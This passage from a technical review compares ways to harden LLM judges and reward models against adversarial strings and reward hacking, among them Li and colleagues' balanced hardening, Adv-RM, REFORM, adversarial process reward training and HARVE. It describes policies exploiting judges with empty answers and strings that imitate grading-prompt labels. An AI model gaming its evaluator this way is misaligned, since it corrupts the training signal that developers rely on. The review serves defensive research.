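| Qwen3-30B | Plain | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | Plain | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | None | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | Plain | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | Balanced | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Hardening was almost completely effective for Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model that had previously accepted nearly anything. All the hardened judges in the table still accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers, though Li and colleagues caution that those answers had the same format as the training examples.

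For Omni-Judge, plain sampling eliminated errors on the kinds of string in the sample but did not reduce errors on the other kinds. Of the 265 training strings, 230 belonged to two kinds, and each of the five rarest kinds had at most two strings. One rare kind, which imitates the label that introduces the reference answer in a grading prompt, caused 99% of the remaining errors on one of the four datasets. Balancing the sample across kinds raised the share of a kind with two strings from under 1% of the sampled strings to about 11%, and the held-out error rate fell to 10.0%.

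Other choices of examples made Omni-Judge much worse than no hardening at all. When the researchers trained it on only the ten strings that had worked on the most questions, the held-out rate rose from 30.4% to 98.2%. They also tried picking a few strings from each kind:

| Number of different strings | Held-out strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 100% |
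| 20 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 100% |

A lack of balance can't fully explain the failure at 50 strings. Li and colleagues blame it because 41 of the 50 came from two kinds. But the two largest kinds made up an even bigger share of the full set of 265 (87%, compared with 82%), and plain sampling from that set gave a held-out rate of only 32.3%. They trained once per setting, so some of these swings may be chance differences between training runs.

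Balancing still helped on 3,954 new strings from a second search, where Omni-Judge's rate was 31% after plain hardening and 12.3% after balanced hardening. The advantage therefore wasn't due to a lucky choice of test strings, though it could still be due to a lucky training run. Like Omni-Judge's earlier results, these rates depend on its first word and may not carry over to ordinary use.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues tested what they call the Master-RM recipe, which left Omni-Judge with a held-out rate of 15.0%. The name is misleading because they trained on the ten trivial responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM on 20,000 opening sentences and none of those ten. The result therefore does not show how well Zhao and colleagues' method would have worked on Omni-Judge.

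The comparison also lacks a version of Qwen3-30B trained only on ordinary right and wrong answers. That kind of training made Multi-sub RM much more resistant than its base model, even without deliberately added attacks. Some of Qwen3-30B's improvement could therefore come from general training in judging answers rather than from the attack strings.

### Attacking the hardened judges again

A hardened judge may have learned to reject only the strings it was trained on, so Li and colleagues repeated their search for adversarial strings on the hardened versions of Qwen3-30B and Omni-Judge. The new strings changed none of 807 verdicts by Qwen3-30B and none of 50 by Omni-Judge.

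The result for Qwen3-30B is strong because the same kind of search had succeeded on every question before hardening. The result for Omni-Judge means little. Its weakness was to strings from other models, so searching on that judge had found almost nothing even before hardening. Both results depend on a single search method, and an attacker using gradients might still succeed.

The researchers then tested whether hardening protects a training run. They trained the same small policy as in their other runs on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge supplying the reward and ten times with the plainly hardened one.

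| Result on MATH | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, average | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs in which answers shrank below 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If hardening made no difference, collapses would split at least as unevenly as five to zero about 3% of the time. The counts of wrongly accepted answers are stronger evidence (p = 0.0002). On GSM8K, collapses fell from three of ten to none, and the median number of wrong answers accepted fell from 86 to 17.

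Most of the exploitation used empty answers, which made up 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted across both datasets. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty answers in 20 runs, compared with 11,594 for the original. Li and colleagues describe this as generalisation, because they had searched for strings, not blank responses.

Two of the hardened runs on MATH still ended with very short answers, so a better judge did not guarantee a useful policy. The runs also can't show whether balancing helps, because plain and balanced hardening worked equally well for Qwen3-30B. The paper does not report training a larger policy against the hardened judge.

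### Using an attacker to find the examples

Attacks that use opening sentences and short strings cover only the weaknesses that researchers thought to look for. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses in scalar reward models with a method called Adv-RM. They rewarded an attacking policy for writing responses that the target reward model rates highly and another reward model rates very poorly. They treated this disagreement as a sign that the response was bad, so no person had to label it.

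Each successful attack became the rejected response in a new preference pair, with an above-average ordinary response as the preferred one. In these pairs, only the rejected response has the exploited feature, and ordinary preference data contain few such pairs.

The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Adding more pairs per round worsened the policies trained afterwards, possibly because the attacks were too similar. Omni-Judge's results also suggest that a narrow set of examples is a problem.

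Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main drawback was computing time, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The method can also miss a weakness that both reward models share, because both would then give the bad response a high score.

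Adv-RM used reinforcement learning to train the attacker but trained the evaluator with the usual supervised loss. Its results are therefore evidence that well-chosen training examples make an evaluator more robust, not that training it with reinforcement learning does.

For REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model itself to steer a language model towards good responses that the reward model scores too low. They also steered a language model trained on reversed preferences towards bad responses that the reward model scores too high. They generated these responses for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. For one dataset, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

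The retrained models were more robust on average when the researchers made test responses longer, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They were slightly less robust when harmful words appeared in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so accuracy fell by about three pairs on the first and nine on the second. Pathmanathan and Huang say their method cannot generate every possible failure, and they do not claim universal robustness.

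### Training the evaluator by reinforcement learning too

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained both sides by reinforcement learning. A generator takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and tries to turn it into a plausible mistake. A process reward model then has to classify the step as correct or incorrect. Both start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they receive these rewards:

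| Outcome | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong, model accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| Step is wrong, model rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| Step is still correct, model accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| Step is still correct, model rejects it | −1 | −1 |

An algorithm checks whether the altered step is really wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with the reference solution. The generator and the process reward model are trained in turns. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps from the dataset, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator. Including the earlier versions is meant to keep the reward model from forgetting old mistakes as it learns new ones.

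The researchers measured how well the resulting evaluator helped other models solve problems. gpt-oss-120b averaged 83.3% accuracy over five benchmarks with this evaluator and 80.0% with one trained on hard negatives (wrong steps that are difficult to spot). A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 81.8% and 76.2%, respectively. These are simple averages of the individual benchmark scores, because some of the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

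This is the clearest case of an evaluator trained by reinforcement learning on attacks against itself. But the hard-negative evaluator learned from a different set of examples, so the gain may come from the changing examples rather than the objective. In addition, Juneja and colleagues tested resistance to reasoning errors, not meaningless phrases.

The evaluator's remaining errors suggest that its performance depends heavily on the generator that attacks it. For example, it accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series that does not alternate. The researchers suspect that the generator could rarely produce mistakes of this kind. Consistent with this, a larger generator improved results more than a larger process reward model did.

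### Editing a reward model without retraining it

HARVE is a way to repair a scalar reward model without further training. Such a model first converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h

The list of weights, w, is called the reward head. Liu and colleagues, who developed HARVE, collect pairs in which the model prefers a flawed response to a sound one. They average the difference between the two lists h over these pairs to get a direction associated with the mistake, and then remove the part of w that points in this direction:

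new w = w − α × (part of w along the direction)

Suppose w = (4, 3), the sound response has h = (2, 0) and the flawed one has h = (1, 2). The scores are 8 and 10, so the flawed response wins. The difference between the responses is (−1, 2), and the part of w along it is (−0.4, 0.8). Subtracting α times that part from w with α = 1 gives (4.4, 2.2), and both responses score 8.8. With α = 1.25, the new w is (4.5, 2) and the sound response wins 9 to 8.5. In general, α = 1 only removes the reward for the flaw, and a larger value turns it into a penalty. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models.

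They applied the method to each model's three or four weakest types of flaw in RewardHackBench. In their summary, the edited models preferred the sound response 21.1 percentage points more often than the originals and 13.7 points more often than the better fine-tuned versions. Their results for individual models imply larger gains, of about 24 and 17 points. On other types of flaw, three of the eight models became worse, by up to 1.9 points.

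The fine-tuned versions trained on only about 157 flawed pairs, compared with the about 1,000 that Bukharin and colleagues added per round. HARVE may therefore be most useful when developers have few examples of a new exploit and want a quick repair. It needs access to the reward head, so it does not directly apply to judges that write their verdicts. Liu and colleagues did not train policies against the edited models, so their results don't show whether a policy would soon find another direction to exploit.

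### Reinforcement learning or supervised hardening?

A search found no published study comparing supervised learning with reinforcement learning as ways to train the same judge to resist the same adversarial phrases. In the closest experiment, which concerns biases such as tone and length, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included biased examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the judge's bias only slightly. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, also improved on the base model when used alone. The best results came from supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and most of the gain came in the GRPO stage.

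That favours reinforcement learning, but the supervised stage was only a warm-up that mainly taught the judge the output format and how to begin reasoning. It was much less serious an attempt at supervised hardening than Master-RM's training on 180,000 examples. The data also matter. In the same experiment, the bias rate roughly doubled when Zhou and colleagues kept both stages but removed the biased examples.

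The training objectives give a reason to expect the opposite result for phrases that almost always fool the judge. Suppose a judge accepts an empty opening line with probability 0.98. Cross-entropy on the correct label, "no", gives a loss of −log 0.02 = 3.9, which pushes the judge strongly towards rejecting the line. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, which happens 0.98⁸ = 85% of the time with eight attempts. Supervised training might therefore correct the worst weaknesses faster, and reinforcement learning might be more useful once the judge sometimes gets the answer right.

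Master-RM's training set would be convenient for testing this. Its labels are yes-or-no verdicts, so researchers could train one judge with cross-entropy and another with a reward for correct verdicts, using the same 180,000 examples. Testing the judges with and without written reasoning would show whether any difference came from the objective or from the reasoning.

### How long hardening might last

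A judge retrained on today's attacks will have to grade the output of later models. Singh and colleagues studied a version of this problem without attacks. They trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, using answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the judges on answers from newer, stronger models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

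On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy dropped by 0.9 to 4.1 points with supervised fine-tuning, 1.6 to 5.5 with DPO, and 3.2 to 6.2 with both. Neither method was consistently more durable. The researchers did not test RL-trained judges, so it is unknown whether those would last longer.

Training new judges on the newer answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 4.3 to 7.0 points with DPO. Developers may not need to start from scratch, though. When Singh and colleagues continued training their three older DPO judges on newer answers, all came within 3.3 points of the fully retrained judges, and two came within one point.

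Almost all the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in training, by as much as 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same models as before.

These results suggest that resistance to phrases could fade too. Newer policies may open their answers differently or use different chat markers, and a judge trained to resist the older ones may not recognise the new ones as empty. Omni-Judge failed on a kind of string that was rare in its training data, which supports this concern, but Master-RM resisted punctuation and foreign words after training on English sentences, which is evidence against it. Singh and colleagues measured the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which may well fade faster than the ability to notice that an answer is missing.

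Measuring the loss directly would require testing one hardened judge against strings from several generations of models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that future chat formats may produce strings that don't fit their nine kinds, and they did not test repeated rounds of hardening.
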